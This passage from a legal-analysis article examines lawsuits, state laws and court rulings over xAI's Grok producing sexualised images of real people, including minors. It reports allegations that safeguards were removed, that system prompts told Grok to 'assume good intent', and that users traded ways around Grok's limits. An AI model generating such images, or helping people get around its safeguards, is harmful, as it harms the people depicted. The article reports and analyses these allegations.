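More cases followed. Two families sued in Arkansas in July over alleged sexual images of their daughters, who were under 15. A Wisconsin woman alleges that someone used Grok to sexualise a school graduation photo taken when she was 14. In another proposed class action, a survivor from California alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse as a small child. Her claim concerns the training data, so it would not depend on whether a user's request excuses the company.

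### Virginia and Oregon

On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies, including X and xAI, under state consumer protection law. Such laws generally forbid businesses from deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly. The states therefore do not have to prove that a missing filter caused a particular victim's injury, as the victim would in a negligence case. Section 230 is also a poor defence for a company accused of misleading people with its own statements.

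AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) sets out Virginia's allegations:

- The companies removed industry-standard safeguards to attract users to Grok and marketed a mode built to produce nudity.
- Published system prompts told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean someone was underage.
- X made misleading statements in January about having stopped edits of real people in revealing clothes, while Grok's separate app and website still allowed sexualised images.
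- The companies were slow to respond when users openly traded ways around Grok's limits.

The company answered that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on X or in Grok. It said that it tests and adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, acts against accounts and notifies the police. The reply mainly describes what xAI does now and leaves out which safeguards Grok's editing button had at launch.

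The system prompt could be strong evidence because it is the company's own written instruction, though it would still matter whether other rules or filters overrode it. The claim about the January statements may be harder to prove. X announced limits on the Grok account, and the share of sexualised pictures there fell, so X can argue that the announcement was accurate and never covered the separate app. The state can reply that ordinary readers would have taken the announcement as a promise about Grok in general.

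Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted ten misleading statements, the penalty would be $25,000. If it instead counted 100,000 misled consumers, the penalty would be $250 million.

### xAI's lawsuits against its users

xAI has brought at least three federal lawsuits against users whom it accuses of making CSAM or NSII. The first, against the man from South Carolina, is in federal court in Texas and alleges that he broke its terms of service. Stanciuc reports that xAI wants damages and a permanent court order barring him. He had been arrested earlier in the year, but the allegations in xAI's suit remain unproven.

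Even if xAI wins, the platform could be liable to the victims. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a California case about a customer attacked outside a bar, the jury assigned 75 percent of the fault to the attacker, 20 percent to the bar for poor security and 5 percent to the customer. Under California negligence rules, a defendant may have to pay all of a victim's economic losses but only its share of the compensation for suffering.

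Suppose a jury awards a victim $100,000 for economic losses and $900,000 for suffering, and finds the user 80 percent at fault and the platform 20 percent. The platform could owe up to the full $100,000 plus 20 percent of the $900,000, or $280,000. The user would owe the remaining $720,000, which the victim may never receive if the user is in prison or has no money. Shifting blame to the user therefore reduces what the platform pays and can leave the victim with less than the court awarded.

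### The Take It Down Act

The main federal law on intimate images is the Take It Down Act, enacted on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, including a realistic AI-made image. The maximum prison sentence is two years for an image of an adult and three for an image of a minor. For images of adults, prosecutors must also prove, among other things, that publishing the image caused harm or was meant to.

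The Act's second part, the 48-hour removal duty, has applied to platforms since 19 May 2026. Platforms need only make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.

Neither the criminal provision nor the removal duty requires a safeguard before launch. The crime is publishing an image, or threatening to, so a user who makes a sexual fake and keeps it private does not commit it. The removal duty begins only when someone complains about a published image. A platform could launch a photo editor with no filter and meet this duty if it answered every complaint in time. It is also uncertain whether a company "knowingly" publishes a picture when its software posts it automatically.

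The Act also doesn't cover images of people in ordinary underwear or swimwear, because it defines an intimate image as one that shows exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit conduct. Much of what Grok posted in January would therefore fall outside the Act, as it would outside the EU's ban.

### Minnesota's ban on the tool

Minnesota has gone further than Congress. On 7 May 2026, the governor signed a law that forbids companies from letting people use a tool to "nudify" someone. Only one legislator voted against it. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the law's definition, under which a tool nudifies a photo if it realistically depicts an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The law applies to general tools as well as specialised ones. A company can hardly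 comply without installing a safeguard before anyone in Minnesota uses the tool, though the law does not explicitly require testing.

Minnesota can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows such a use, and victims can sue for damages. The law exempts tools that require substantial human skill. It covers some pictures that the Take It Down Act and the EU's ban leave out. Minnesota argues that the law applies when a tool puts a fully clothed person in a skimpy swimsuit, because the person did not choose to show the parts of the body that the swimsuit exposes.

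Other state laws are narrower. A Texas law in force since January 2026 prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. A general photo editor has other purposes, so that law would not normally require it to have safeguards.

Even with a good filter, a platform could face large penalties in Minnesota. The invented feature's first filter lets through 1,500 harmful requests a day. If 1.7 percent came from Minnesota, roughly the state's share of the US population, that would be about 25 requests a day, with maximum penalties of about $12.75 million a day. With a second, independent filter, the daily maximum would still be more than $600,000. The obvious response is to switch off the relevant function in Minnesota, which protects victims but also stops harmless edits.

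xAI did restrict Grok in the state after the law took effect on 1 August, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. It had already sued on 27 July to block the law.

### The free-speech objection

xAI argues that the law is "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech and the tools of visual expression", as CBS News quotes it. American courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, which means the state must usually show that no less restrictive rule would work as well. If a law regulates conduct and only incidentally affects speech, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass.

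Minnesota replies that it regulates a tool, not what anyone says with it, and compares the technology to a lock pick. It also argues that xAI is not speaking when users make pictures. These arguments would help the state win, but if a court accepted them without limits, a state could also ban software for making political cartoons and claim that it was regulating only the software.

xAI has several more specific objections. It claims that the law bans pictures without nudity, makes no exception for satire, art, medicine or consent, and punishes companies that forbid abuse and try to prevent it. According to Fortune (2026), the company also objects that the definition of an intimate part includes parts of the body that people routinely display in public.

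Minnesota's answer to the objection about satire is partly convincing. The law covers only pictures realistic enough to fool a reasonable person, so an obvious cartoon is safe. But some satire works because it looks real, and the state's suggestion that people could make it with Photoshop doesn't much help those who lack the skill. On consent, the state argues that an adult who wants a nude photo of herself can take one. That doesn't address a swimwear model who agrees to let a company edit her catalogue pictures. An exception for clear consent, like the one in the EU's ban, would allow such edits without leaving many victims unprotected.

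Removal laws are xAI's main example of a less restrictive alternative. Minnesota replies that these laws work only after somebody finds the picture, and that more than half of victims do not know who made it. This is a strong answer because the victim may already have been humiliated by the time the picture is found. It justifies a duty to prevent the pictures, but not necessarily a penalty when reasonable precautions fail.

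Free-speech groups have criticised the law too. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) notes that the law could cover someone who edits a photo of themselves. It adds that Minnesota's highest court had already shown the legislature how to write a narrower law when the court upheld the state's ban on sharing real intimate images. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill but now argues that the final one does not balance free speech with remedies for victims.

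Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, considers what a company must know before a state can punish it, another question that the case may settle. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court rejected a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents, because shops would then sell only books that somebody had inspected. A company can automatically check every picture its tool generates, while a bookseller could not check every page, so a duty to use reasonable filters seems easier to defend. But Minnesota's law holds a company liable even if its filter is as good as any available.

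Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block Minnesota's nudification ban while xAI's lawsuit continued. On 4 September, he found that xAI's delay of almost three months before suing suggested that it did not fear irreparable harm (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He also gave great weight to the harm that the law was meant to prevent. *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department had supported xAI and that Frank left the First Amendment question for later.

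Frank's order cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate that Grok made 3 million sexualised images. The researchers did not see the original photos, so the estimate does not show how many of the images Minnesota's law would ban.

On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, paused enforcement of Minnesota's ban during xAI's appeal. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) describes the order as one sentence long, with no reasons. Courts normally consider an appeal's chance of success before granting such a pause, so the order is a mildly bad sign for the state, but it is unclear which of xAI's arguments the judges found persuasive.

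### Which rulings are pending

The table shows the main disputes as of 5 December 2026.

| Case | Legal theory | Stage | What a ruling could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI against Minnesota | First Amendment | Appeal pending, with the law on hold | Whether a state can punish the provider of a tool that had reasonable safeguards |
| Private class actions in San José | Negligence, defective design and child-exploitation law, among others | No ruling on liability; judge refused to pause or move one case | Whether Section 230 covers requested pictures and whether Grok's design was defective |
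| Virginia and Oregon against Musk's companies | Consumer protection | Filed on 23 November | Whether missing safeguards and claims about fixes broke state law |
| xAI against users | Breach of its terms, in the first case | At least three suits filed | What a user owes the company |

The Eighth Circuit may decide the appeal without resolving every constitutional question, because Frank has not yet ruled on the merits. Its decision would bind federal courts in Arkansas, where two families are suing xAI, but not those in California. The class actions in San José are more likely to produce a ruling on the material contribution test, unless xAI settles first.
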